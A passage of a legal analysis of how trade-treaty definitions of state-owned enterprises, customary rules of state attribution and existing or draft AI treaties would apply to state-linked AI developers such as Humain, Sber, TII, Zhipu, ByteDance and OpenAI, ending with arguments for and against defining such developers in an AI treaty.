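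The revenue exemption would probably help Humain. Its first fiscal year lasted less than eight months, and its revenue for that year is not public. If that revenue was below the threshold, which was about US$300 million under the CPTPP for 2022 to 2024, Humain would be exempt from the main duties until 2029. It plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030.

Even without that exemption, the treaties would treat its finances differently:

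- **Start-up capital.** Under Article 17.7.6 in Global Affairs Canada's text of the CPTPP, the initial capital of a state-owned company that mainly supplies services at home cannot count as harming other members through the services it exports. The USMCA has no such rule. Aramco's US$2.6 billion came more than a year after the launch, so it may not be "initial" capital.
- **Aramco as a customer.** Aramco plans to use Humain's services in its own operations. If it overpaid, only USTR's model would expressly treat the excess as assistance. The USMCA's definition mentions generous purchases of goods but not of services, and the CPTPP's mentions neither.
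- **Humain as an investor.** Its planned venture fund will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ staff in the country, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. One analyst she quotes calls this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The model text would require such investments to follow commercial considerations, and treats industrial policy goals as normally inconsistent with them. The CPTPP and the USMCA exempt share purchases from their rules on commercial conduct.

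Under wording like Article 22(1) of the Energy Charter Treaty, Humain would be a state enterprise. The government would have to ensure that the company's sales complied with the treaty, but probably not that its training runs did.

The customary tests are harder to satisfy. Nothing public suggests that Humain exercises governmental power, so Article 5 of the ILC Articles does not apply. It is arguable whether Article 8 does. PIF presented the plan to combine its AI assets with Aramco's as part of a drive to make Saudi Arabia a global AI hub, and one of its deputy governors called the completed deal "fully aligned with PIF's strategic objectives", as Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia’s AI Capabilities* reports. The majority in *Tulip* looked for this kind of public purpose and did not find it.

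But these statements concern the company's ownership and growth, not any particular model. In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the analyst Jesse Marks offers less political explanations, suggesting that Saudi Arabia may be lining up its state institutions behind one AI industry, or that Humain may simply be struggling to attract private money. A board minute recording an official's order to train a particular model would settle the question, but Humain would have no reason to publish it.

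### Sber

Sber, Russia's largest bank, develops the GigaChat models. Russia's finance ministry holds 50 per cent plus one share of Sber's capital on behalf of the National Wealth Fund. The fund is a pool of budget money, not an enterprise, so the state owns the shares directly and the CPTPP's exclusion for sovereign wealth funds does not apply. Sber meets every trade-treaty definition of a state-owned enterprise.

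Sber meets the share capital test by a single share. If the ministry sold that share, the state would still have about 52 per cent of the votes, because the bank's preference shares normally carry none, so Sber would still be covered. The ministry would have to sell about another 2 per cent of the bank to reduce the state's votes to half.

None of the exemptions covers Sber's AI work. The trade chapters exempt some financial services that a bank supplies under a government mandate, such as export finance, but a language model is not a financial service. USTR's model exempts state-owned financial intermediaries altogether unless they lend directly to the public and set the terms, as Sber does. USTR's model would therefore exclude a state development bank that lent only through other banks, along with any AI laboratory within that bank.

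The revenue threshold applies to the whole company, and Sber, a large bank, is far above it, so GigaChat is covered even if it earns almost nothing. If Sber moved the same engineers into a new subsidiary, that subsidiary could be exempt for at least three years.

Energy Charter-style wording would cover Sber's sales. Under customary international law, its training runs would not count as acts of the Russian state on the known facts, because majority state ownership is not enough and training a model is not an exercise of governmental power. If evidence showed that a ministry had ordered a particular run, that run would be attributable to Russia under Article 8.

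### The Technology Innovation Institute

TII, which develops the Falcon models and publishes their weights, is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. None of the trade definitions covers TII, although no company on this list is closer to a state.

A research institute that is publicly funded and gives its main product away does not meet the commercial activity requirement, because it is not mainly selling anything for profit. USTR's model has dropped the profit condition for companies that mainly produce goods, but kept it for those that mainly supply services. An institute that offered AI services at cost would therefore not be a public enterprise, although a state chip factory that sold to the public at cost would be.

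TII would probably count as a state-owned enterprise if its accounts showed that most of its work was profitable contract research for paying clients. The research council has also set up a company, AI71, that sells products based on Falcon. AI71 looks commercial and might well be covered, but the rules would then apply to the company that sells the products and not to TII, which trains the models.

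The Energy Charter's wording works better here, because Article 22(1) covers the "sale or provision" of goods and services, and an institute provides a model even when it charges nothing. But the article applies to a state "enterprise", and a research institute may not be one.

Customary law offers the most direct route to attribution, through Article 4. If Abu Dhabi's law makes TII part of the council, TII is an organ of the state and everything it does in that capacity, including a training run, is the conduct of the United Arab Emirates. If TII is a separate legal person, attribution is less certain. Research is not a governmental power under Article 5, but the council might have directed a run, which would bring it under Article 8. A formal council decision would be easier to prove than an informal word to a company's managers. The outcome therefore depends mainly on TII's founding law.

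If the United Arab Emirates used its accession talks to negotiate an exemption for local governments' companies as wide as Malaysia's, most of the country's AI sector could fall within it. Abu Dhabi's institutions dominate that sector, and Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates, not the federal government. The exemption would not change whether the companies' conduct is attributed to the state.

### Zhipu

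Zhipu (legal name Knowledge Atlas Technology, also known as Z.ai) grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It raised about HK$4.35 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Linklaters (2026), its legal adviser on the listing. A summary of the prospectus published on Webull lists state-owned capital among Zhipu's early investors, alongside industrial companies and venture funds, but gives no percentages.

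etnet's *Company Information* lists the chairman, Liu Debing, as holding 20.82 per cent of all shares in January 2026. State investors would need about 63 per cent of the remaining shares to have a majority, which is very unlikely with so many private investors. The same page lists nine directors, three of them executives, three independent and three ordinary non-executives. State funds would be two seats short of a board majority even if they had chosen all three ordinary non-executives.

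Zhipu is almost certainly outside the CPTPP's definition. The USMCA's test of control through a minority stake is slightly easier to meet, but the complaining government would need evidence that several state funds voted together and usually prevailed. The main missing fact is the size of the funds' combined stake. At 15 per cent the argument would fail, but at 30 per cent the state would be the largest shareholder and, under the presumption in the United States–Singapore agreement, would have to show that it had no effective influence.

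The result under USTR's model would also depend on whether any Communist Party organisation in the company can determine or initiate important decisions, such as a large purchase of chips. Zhipu's public shareholder and board data do not show whether one can.

Even if Zhipu met a definition, it would be exempt until 2029 because its 2025 revenue was surely below the CPTPP's threshold of about 2 billion yuan. It earned 190 million yuan in the first half of 2025, so it would have needed about 1.8 billion in the second half to reach the threshold. That is almost twice its revenue for the first half of 2026, which was 954 million yuan (US$142 million), according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. Analysts expect 5 billion yuan for all of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). If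 revenue is below 2 billion yuan instead, the exemption will last another year.

Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding software vulnerabilities, though not on harder tests of exploiting them. A company can apparently reach that level while still being too small for the trade chapters' rules to cover.

The Energy Charter Treaty does not define "state enterprise," and Zhipu is not obviously one. No public evidence suggests that Zhipu exercises governmental powers under Article 5 of the ILC Articles on State Responsibility or acts on state instructions under Article 8.

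### ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin, develops the Doubao models. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese operating subsidiary and, according to press reports at the time, gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. Private investors, the founder and employees own the parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

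One director in three is not a majority, so the subsidiary is outside the CPTPP's definition. Under the USMCA and USTR's model, the answer depends on whether the state's rights let it determine important matters, and on whether a panel would dismiss those rights as minority protections. A 1 per cent investor would not normally get a board seat, which suggests that the state's rights go beyond minority protection. But a single director can be outvoted unless the articles of association, which are missing from the evidence, require unanimity for certain decisions.

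The second problem, which the invented company with a special share did not have, is that the definitions apply to each enterprise separately and the state's stake is in one subsidiary. If another subsidiary trains Doubao, and the one with the state's stake does not control it, the special share does not show who controls the training. A government that wanted influence over the models would need rights in the parent, in the subsidiary that trains them, or over the chips.

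The Energy Charter Treaty's paragraph on privileged companies would apply only if the government had given ByteDance exclusive or special privileges, and a shareholding is not a privilege of that kind. Under customary international law, the government's special share might help show how an instruction reached the managers, but a claimant would still have to prove that the government gave the instruction.

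### OpenAI

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The US government was not among the announced holders. The only evident state link through shares is MGX, a smaller investor backed by the Abu Dhabi state, and that link is far too small to matter under any of the definitions.

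In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to US$200 million. Under USTR's model, a panel could at most consider the contract as evidence of control. It would be weak evidence, because the contract's full value is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which The Standard puts at more than US$25 billion earlier in 2026. Even defence work ten times as large would be less than a tenth of that revenue.

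The result would differ for a small laboratory that depended on defence work, or if the government bought shares that gave it real power over the company. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but agreed not to take a board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would probably not amount to control under the USMCA.

The Energy Charter's wording does not cover OpenAI either. OpenAI is not a state enterprise, and its Defense Department contract is hardly an exclusive privilege, since competitors received similar ones. It also does not exercise governmental power when it trains a model. Article 8 would apply only if the contract or an official required the forbidden training run. Evidence of that would be unusually hard to get because the terms of classified contracts are secret.

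### The results

| Developer and state link | CPTPP | USMCA | US model text | Exemption under the CPTPP and USMCA | Energy Charter wording | Article 5 | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain: 51% PIF, 49% Aramco (2026) | Arguable, probably covered | Covered | Covered | Revenue, probably until 2029 | Covered for sales | Not covered | Arguable |
| Sber: state holds 50% plus one share (2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered | None for AI work | Covered for sales | Not covered | Not covered without proof of an order |
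| TII: government research body (2025) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Fails the commercial test | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable, but Article 4 may cover it |
| Zhipu: minority state funds, size unknown (2026) | Not covered | Arguable, probably not | Arguable | Revenue, until at least 2029 | Arguable, probably not | Not covered | Not covered without proof of an order |
| ByteDance: 1% special stake in a subsidiary (2021) | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable | None | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered without proof of an order |
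| OpenAI: defence contracts, no US state shares (2025) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not needed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered without proof of an order |

The CPTPP's definition closely follows shareholdings, so it clearly covers Sber, probably covers Humain, and almost automatically excludes Zhipu and ByteDance. The wider definitions in the USMCA and USTR's model make coverage of the two Chinese companies arguable, but the decisive facts are in voting records, articles of association and party committees' rules. The wider definitions are an improvement only if somebody can obtain those documents.

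USTR's model is the only trade definition designed to cover companies that a government influences without owning any shares, and none of the six developers clearly fits it. The American laboratory sells to the government but is not controlled by it. The most likely example would be a private Chinese developer whose party committee made its major decisions, but outsiders cannot easily tell which companies, if any, are run this way.

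The exemptions matter more than the definitions. Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, only Sber would face the full set of duties today. Humain and Zhipu would avoid the main duties because they are young or have little revenue, and TII would avoid them because it doesn't sell. Sber's state link is the easiest to see, but Sber may not be the developer that parties to an AI treaty would worry about most.

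Customary international law ranks the developers in almost the reverse order. TII, which no trade definition covers, is the most likely to make its state directly responsible for a training run, while Sber, which every trade definition covers, probably would not. The rankings differ because trade negotiators wanted to cover state bodies that operate commercially, while the customary tests are meant to identify companies that act like the state.

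OpenAI falls outside every test, assuming no official has ordered a particular run. ByteDance and Zhipu may too, depending on facts that are not public. In those cases, neither the United States nor China would be responsible for the developers' conduct itself, but either could still be responsible for breaching its own duty to regulate private developers.

### Ownership that may change

Some of these answers may change. Humain's chief executive wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to Hancock. If Humain issued new shares equal to a fifth of its enlarged capital, PIF's stake would fall from 51 to 40.8 per cent and Aramco's from 49 to 39.2 per cent. The state would still control 80 per cent of the votes, but neither shareholder alone would have a majority. PIF would lose its majority even if the new shares made up only 2 per cent of the total.

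The USMCA would add the two stakes together, but the CPTPP's definition has no rule for doing so. A government could argue that the stakes should be counted separately, because the CPTPP's transparency article refers to what the state and its companies "cumulatively own" and the definition does not. A panel would probably still count both stakes, but Humain's coverage could go from probable to seriously disputed without the state losing any real power.

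Zhipu's plans are less significant. It intends to raise 15 billion yuan in a second listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). At its market value in late August, the new shares would amount to 3 or 4 per cent of the company. The state's share would rise noticeably only if state funds bought most of the new shares and also bought from existing holders.

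The largest change may come in Abu Dhabi. Hancock reports that G42, an AI company backed by the state fund Mubadala, has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. G42 apparently wants to secure its access to chips, because its right to buy advanced American chips without a licence runs only until 2027 unless it changes its structure. An American majority would normally take G42 outside the CPTPP's definition of a state-owned enterprise, even if Abu Dhabi kept influence through contracts, energy supply or a minority veto. Kim expected governments to restructure their holdings to avoid the trade rules, but American export controls could lead G42 to restructure before any such rule applies.

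## Whom existing AI agreements and drafts cover

The trade chapters cover companies according to who owns and controls them. Existing AI agreements and drafts use other criteria, mainly whether a company is working for a government and whether it operates within a state's jurisdiction. None of the main AI texts defines a state-owned developer.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes as the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters were thinking of matters such as automated decisions about welfare or asylum, and it does not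 limit the size of models.

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private actors, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention, "on their behalf" covers private actors to whom an authority delegates its responsibilities or whom it directs to act, for example under a contract or through public procurement. "Public authority" means any public-law body at any level of government, and any private person exercising official authority. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but governments negotiated it together with the text, so a court could use it as evidence of what they meant.

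Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, matches these categories to the customary tests. Public authorities correspond to Article 4 of the ILC Articles, delegation to Article 5 and direction to Article 8. On her reading, the conduct of private actors is attributable to the state only if they are in the first group.

The convention matches the customary tests less closely than she suggests. Suppose a welfare ministry hires a company to run a model that flags suspicious benefit claims. Under the customary tests, a wrongful flag would be the state's act only if the company was exercising governmental authority or following the ministry's instructions on that point. Under the convention, it is probably enough that the company does the work for the ministry.

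Article 3 may not be a rule of attribution. It requires each party to "apply" the convention to these activities, which the explanatory report paraphrases as a duty to ensure that they comply. That looks like a primary rule with a defined scope, as in the trade chapters, except that the scope depends on work done for the state instead of state shareholding. The difference between a primary rule and a rule of attribution would matter if the contractor broke the rules despite careful supervision, because the ministry could argue that it had applied the convention properly. That argument would be weaker where human rights were at stake, since the explanatory report treats bringing domestic law into line with those rights as an obligation of result.

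State ownership alone does not put a company in the first group. If Russia were a party, Sber would be in the second group when it sold its chatbot to the public and in the first when it ran a service for a ministry. A public research institute like TII would be in the first group if public law governed it, whether or not it sold anything. This improves on the trade definitions, which exclude TII because it is not commercial.

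The duty for the second group leaves governments a great deal of choice. Each must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to other private actors or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second. The EU also chose the first, but will implement it mainly through its own AI Act. Its declaration refers to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, which does not clearly cover a company that trains a model without releasing it.

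The first public drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The July 2023 version dropped this coverage of private actors, leaving states to regulate them indirectly. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has always held that such a treaty should cover private actors. Stoyanova concludes that the change reduced protection, but she cannot show which governments wanted it because their negotiating positions are confidential.

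The exemptions would matter more for frontier AI than the line between the two groups:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "regardless of the type of entities" that carry them out. A private contractor and a military laboratory are equally exempt. If a system also serves other purposes, the convention still covers those uses, and other international law continues to apply.
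- **National defence.** Defence matters are outside the convention altogether, because the Council of Europe's founding statute leaves them out of its remit.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, its design and development should in principle comply too.

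A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own use without coming under the convention, whoever owned it.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so. The United States has signed but not ratified. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed, so OpenAI is the only one of the six developers in the previous section whose home government has signed.

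Portfolio points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it. But a government seems unlikely to breach so general a duty by leaving a developer unregulated. Portfolio suggests that some governments are hesitating because entry into force would create a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor compliance.

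### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The draft is a model for governments that agree, and it includes a warning that its writers are not experts in international law.

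The draft would bind only states. Under Article I, each party must not develop superintelligence "by any means" and must prohibit and prevent its development within its borders and jurisdiction. Under Article IV, a party may not conduct a training run above 10²⁴ operations, or further training of an existing model above 10²³, and may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each party must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency before they start, whether the state or a company conducts them.

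These limits are low. The hypothetical state laboratory with 100,000 chips, which needed 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, would pass 10²⁴ in about seven hours.

The draft's hardware rules also apply regardless of who owns the chips. Under Article V, any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. A developer that stayed within this limit could hardly break the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about five years to perform that many. The same chips could reach the reporting level in 18 days.

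Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty defines AI, training runs, chips and clusters, but not developers or state-linked companies. Article IV sets the same limits for state laboratories as for private ones, but a state breaches it as soon as it conducts a forbidden run itself, whereas it breaches it over a private run only if it permits that run. This suggests that the state must have known of the private run or at least neglected to look for it. The duty in Article I to "prevent" development probably has the same limit. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available, not to succeed.

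If engineers at a ministry train a model above the limit and hide it from a conscientious government, the state has still broken the treaty. If the engineers work for a private company, the state probably has not, provided that it reports and halts the run when it finds out, as Article IV requires. The same would be true of a state-owned company unless a test in customary international law attributed its conduct to the state. The draft does not mention those tests, so they would apply, and lawyers would argue over a state-owned laboratory as they did in *Tulip*.

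The draft is better than the trade chapters on one point. Article I also forbids a state to "seek to develop" superintelligence by any means, so a government that ordered a company to exceed the limit could hardly defend itself by arguing that it did not do the training. Article II counts any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the complaining state need not prove what the government intended.

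Article I would also deny AI chips to countries that had not joined the treaty. The parties could refuse to sell to those countries, but a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without that state's consent.

Researchers at the same institute later proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that also relies on limiting computing power and tracking chips.

### Two older treaties that cover private actors

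Governments have regulated dangerous private activity before, whether or not the state had a stake in it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a radical example. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but each state bears international responsibility for its "national activities" there, whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The state must also authorise and continually supervise its companies.

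In December 2021, for example, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites of the American company SpaceX, and noted that states are responsible for the space activities of non-governmental entities. China did not need to allege that the US government owned shares in SpaceX or had ordered its actions. The United States replied that it had not found a significant risk of collision.

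Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI attributes a company's conduct to the state or only requires the state to supervise it. The article makes states responsible for "assuring" that national activities comply with the treaty, which resembles the "responsibility to ensure" that the seabed Chamber read as a duty of diligence. But the first part of the sentence makes the state responsible for the activities themselves, and it would add little if careful supervision were always a defence. Attribution therefore seems the better reading, and it makes Article VI a strong candidate for what Milanovic calls a positive special rule.

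The treaty does not define "national activities", so the difficulty is in deciding which country a company's activity belongs to, rather than whether the company is tied to the government. For satellites, the place of launch and the operator's nationality usually provide an answer. AI developers can be harder to place. If ByteDance, with its Cayman Islands parent and Chinese operations, trained a model in a rented data centre in a third country, three states could each say that the training run was another state's national activity.

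The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the superintelligence draft, which cites its inspection agency as a precedent. Article I forbids states to develop, produce or use chemical weapons. Under Article VII, each state must also prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and must make it a crime. A company's breach does not become the state's breach. In 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway. If the convention had been in force, Japan would have had to prohibit the sect's work and make it a crime, but the attack would not have counted as Japan's own use of a chemical weapon.

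The duty is weaker abroad, where a state must extend its criminal law to its own nationals but the clause mentions only natural persons. If an AI treaty copied this clause, a company that rented a foreign data centre for a forbidden run could escape its home state's ban, though its engineers would not. The host state would have to stop the run if it was a party to the treaty.

Article I of the convention also forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. The Energy Charter Treaty's rules on encouragement cover only state enterprises and privileged companies, but this rule would also apply to a ministry that hinted to a private developer that a forbidden training run would be welcome.

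The convention's reporting rules also apply regardless of ownership. A government must declare every plant site where a plant makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals, such as phosgene. A computing threshold in an AI treaty would likewise trigger reporting no matter who the owner is.

The table applies the wording of the four texts to a cap on training runs. In each case the developer exceeds the cap, and the government has good laws and did not know of the run.

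| Wording | Defence ministry's own laboratory | State-owned company, no orders | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, Article 3 | Exempt | Looser duty, probably no breach | Looser duty, probably no breach |
| Superintelligence draft, Articles I and IV | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Breach | Breach on the wider reading | Breach on the wider reading |
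| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles I and VII | Breach | No breach | No breach |

For the state-owned company, the result in the Council of Europe row assumes that the company was not training the model for a public authority. Its results in the other rows assume that no test under customary international law attributes the training run to the state.

### What binds states in December 2026

The two older treaties bind nearly all the states that matter for AI, including the United States, China and Russia, but neither concerns AI. Diplomats have produced one new AI treaty in 2026, which regulates cooperation between governments, not the conduct of developers.

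In July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article account, any state may apply to join, and the organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include sharing practices, aligning technical standards and matching supply with demand. Companies may contribute money if the governing council approves, but the members are states. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day produce binding rules without a further treaty, but the functions he lists refer to coordination and consensus, which is weak support for that view.

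The Waico agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China ratified it first, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), which puts the number of founding members at 38. Russia's government has accepted the agreement by decree. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the effective date of both the decree and the agreement, but the agreement's date is doubtful without a third ratification. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country signed in July. Even for members, nothing in Magliveras's account would make a government responsible for a developer's training run.

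The other developments are political. On 21 September, leaders called for control of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. International law can treat a government's public declaration as binding if it shows an intention to be bound, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about French promises to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A call for common action does not show that intention. The United States has also opposed global governance of AI, and in September 2025 its representative told the UN Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control. According to Magliveras, the UN's own initiatives, including the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, cannot produce binding rules either.

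The US government has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September. A channel for discussing incidents could be useful after a forbidden training run, because one government could ask the other whether it knew about the run. But agreeing to talk does not oblige either government to control its developers, and an answer given in confidence might not be usable as evidence in a dispute.

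The White House accord of 29 September covers what developers do, but it consists of voluntary commitments by companies. If a company broke its commitments, the United States would not be in breach of an international obligation, and no other government could demand compliance.

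## Should an AI treaty define state-linked developers?

Negotiators of an AI treaty could deal with state-linked developers in five ways. They could stay silent and let the customary tests determine when a developer's conduct counts as the state's. They could set an ownership threshold, such as a majority of the shares. They could name the developers in an annex. They could write a control test with a list of factors for a panel to weigh. Or they could require each state to ensure that every developer within its jurisdiction obeys the treaty, perhaps with a stricter duty for state-linked developers.

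A definition of state-linked developers has no effect unless the treaty uses it in a rule of attribution or a duty to ensure. Milanovic calls all rules that link people to a state "ascriptive" and treats attribution rules as one kind. A village police officer cannot bind his country to a treaty, for example, but if he tortures somebody, the torture is his country's act. Milanovic opposes special rules of attribution, but he accepts that a treaty's primary obligations can include ascriptive rules to settle questions specific to its subject. Most of his criticism therefore does not apply to a definition that only sets the scope of a duty to ensure.

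Scholars do not seem to have debated this choice for AI treaties. The closest arguments concern investment, public procurement and cyber operations.

### The case for a definition

Supporters of a definition can argue that a government should know before a training run starts whether it is responsible for the developer. McLaughlin (2019), in *Defining a State-Owned Enterprise in International Investment Agreements*, lists five things a definition has to settle: whether the enterprise has its own legal personality, how much control the state needs and in what form, which levels of government count, whether the activity is commercial, and what its purpose is. If negotiators leave any of these open, arbitrators will decide it. McLaughlin finds many bilateral investment treaties too vague but credits the Trans-Pacific Partnership with addressing all five.

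Addressing all five points on McLaughlin's list has not produced certainty, since Kim still disagrees with Matsushita and Lim about dominant minority shareholders. The list is still useful to drafters of an AI treaty, but they should say expressly that the definition has no commercial condition, because a panel familiar with trade agreements might otherwise read one in.

A definition might also reduce disputes over proof. Cyber operations raise a similar problem, because the accused state often holds the evidence. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, by a group of Chinese and European lawyers (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), explains that the claimant before a court or tribunal has to prove the facts that make conduct attributable. Some writers would reverse that burden when an attack comes from a state's own infrastructure, but the paper finds no basis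 for this in existing law. There is also no single standard of proof. For charges of exceptional gravity, the International Court of Justice has required something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a treaty that describes dangerous AI as a threat to human survival might make breaches harder to prove.

The parties can change these rules by agreement, for instance by presuming that a state controls any developer that receives more than a certain level of its support. Without such a presumption, a definition only shifts the dispute from who ordered a training run to who controls the company. That helps when a share register can show control, but not much when the evidence is the minutes of a party committee.

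Supporters of a definition are right that Article 8 of the ILC Articles leaves a gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that political sympathy, encouragement, funding, tools and toleration are all insufficient for attribution under it, and a government would probably use these means to help a favoured laboratory. But an ownership threshold would not close the gap, because grants, cheap computing time and contracts do not give the state shares in a developer. Even in trade law, *Interplay of Competition Law and Free Trade Agreements in Regulating State-Owned Enterprises* argues that the CPTPP's definition of a state-owned enterprise may be too narrow. Only a control test or a funding test would cover this kind of support.

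Whether attribution should close the gap is a separate question. Milanovic defends the customary tests partly because they match ordinary intuitions about blame. If a ministry pays for a laboratory's medical research and the laboratory trains a forbidden model, the ministry has not trained the model itself, and a rule that treated it as having done so would be inaccurate. But the ministry may have failed to supervise a laboratory it was well placed to supervise, and that failure would breach a duty to ensure.

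The last argument for a definition is that governments would know what to disclose. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, finds mandatory notification particularly useful where complicated ownership structures hide how much a government owns, but adds that what it covers depends on the definition. Disclosure would also reduce the need for spying. Chen and colleagues disagreed about evidence that a state had gathered unlawfully. The Chinese members thought it should not, in principle, support a public accusation, while the European members thought a state could still rely on it but would have to answer separately for how it got the evidence. Parties that had agreed to exchange the evidence would have less need to settle that dispute.

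This is a good argument for disclosure but a weak one for defining state-linked developers. A treaty could require reports on every developer above a computing threshold, which would avoid the disputes that the trade chapters invite over who counts as state-linked.

### The case against

Opponents can point out that a special rule may shrink a state's responsibility, as it did in *UPS* and *Mesa Power*. Milanovic adds that special rules of attribution can give arbitrary results when one act breaks several rules. Suppose a majority state-owned laboratory trains a model above the cap and, during the same run, lets the model attack a foreign power grid. If the AI treaty attributed the laboratory's conduct to the state and the general law did not, the training run would count as the state's act but the attack would not, even though the state's relationship with the laboratory was the same throughout.

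Negotiators can largely meet both objections by attaching the definition to a duty to ensure and adding a savings clause. The savings clause is a precaution in case a tribunal follows the NAFTA awards instead of Viñuales's alternative reading.

A harder objection to answer is that governments can restructure companies to stay below a threshold. Caixin Global's *China Might Be Able to Reform Its Way Out of SOE Restrictions* (2020), an opinion article, predicted that continued reform of state companies in competitive sectors could sharply reduce the number that meet the CPTPP's definition. Such changes may be genuine reform, and a company should fall outside the definition if the government really gives up control. But it is hard to distinguish that case from one in which the state sells 2 per cent of the shares and keeps control. Presuming that the state controls a company when it holds the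 largest block of votes would help with such share sales. A government could still replace its shares with grants routed through a foundation, so the definition would have to count money and computing power from any public source.

Lists avoid arguments about control, but Lian (2024), in *The Definition of ‘Covered Entities’ under the GPA*, gives good reasons to distrust them. The GPA is the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which opens public purchasing to foreign bidders. It does not define the bodies it covers, so each party lists its own. Other parties can object when one wants to remove a body, and the parties have never agreed on how to tell when government influence has ended. Japan needed 13 years to remove three railway companies from its list.

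AI developers change faster than railways. A list completed in 2024 would already be missing Humain. Moving a laboratory's researchers into a new company is also easier than moving a railway. Negotiators could let a technical body add names quickly, but that body would need criteria for choosing them, which would amount to a definition.

Lists also lead parties to bargain over individual bodies, as they do in the GPA. The European Union withholds coverage of its ports and airports from American bidders, and of its electricity companies from Japanese, Korean and Israeli bidders, until it gets comparable access. China has made six offers over 17 years without joining, and its state-owned companies have been one of the obstacles. If a party cannot stop another from removing a body, it can withdraw equivalent coverage of its own. Lian warns that two parties could abuse this procedure together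 and reduce the agreement's coverage.

Reciprocity makes some sense when governments exchange market access. In an AI treaty, it would mean one country exempting a laboratory because another had done so, leaving both laboratories unsupervised. A general definition makes these exemptions harder to negotiate but does not prevent them, as the exemption annexes to the CPTPP show. To prevent them, negotiators would have to refuse annexes altogether, and some governments might then refuse to sign.

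Lian proposes presuming that the GPA covers every publicly controlled body unless a government proves that the body competes under normal market conditions. A rebuttable presumption would suit an AI treaty, but this ground for rebuttal would not, because a laboratory can face fierce competition and still train a forbidden model. The government should instead have to prove that it has no power over the laboratory's training runs.

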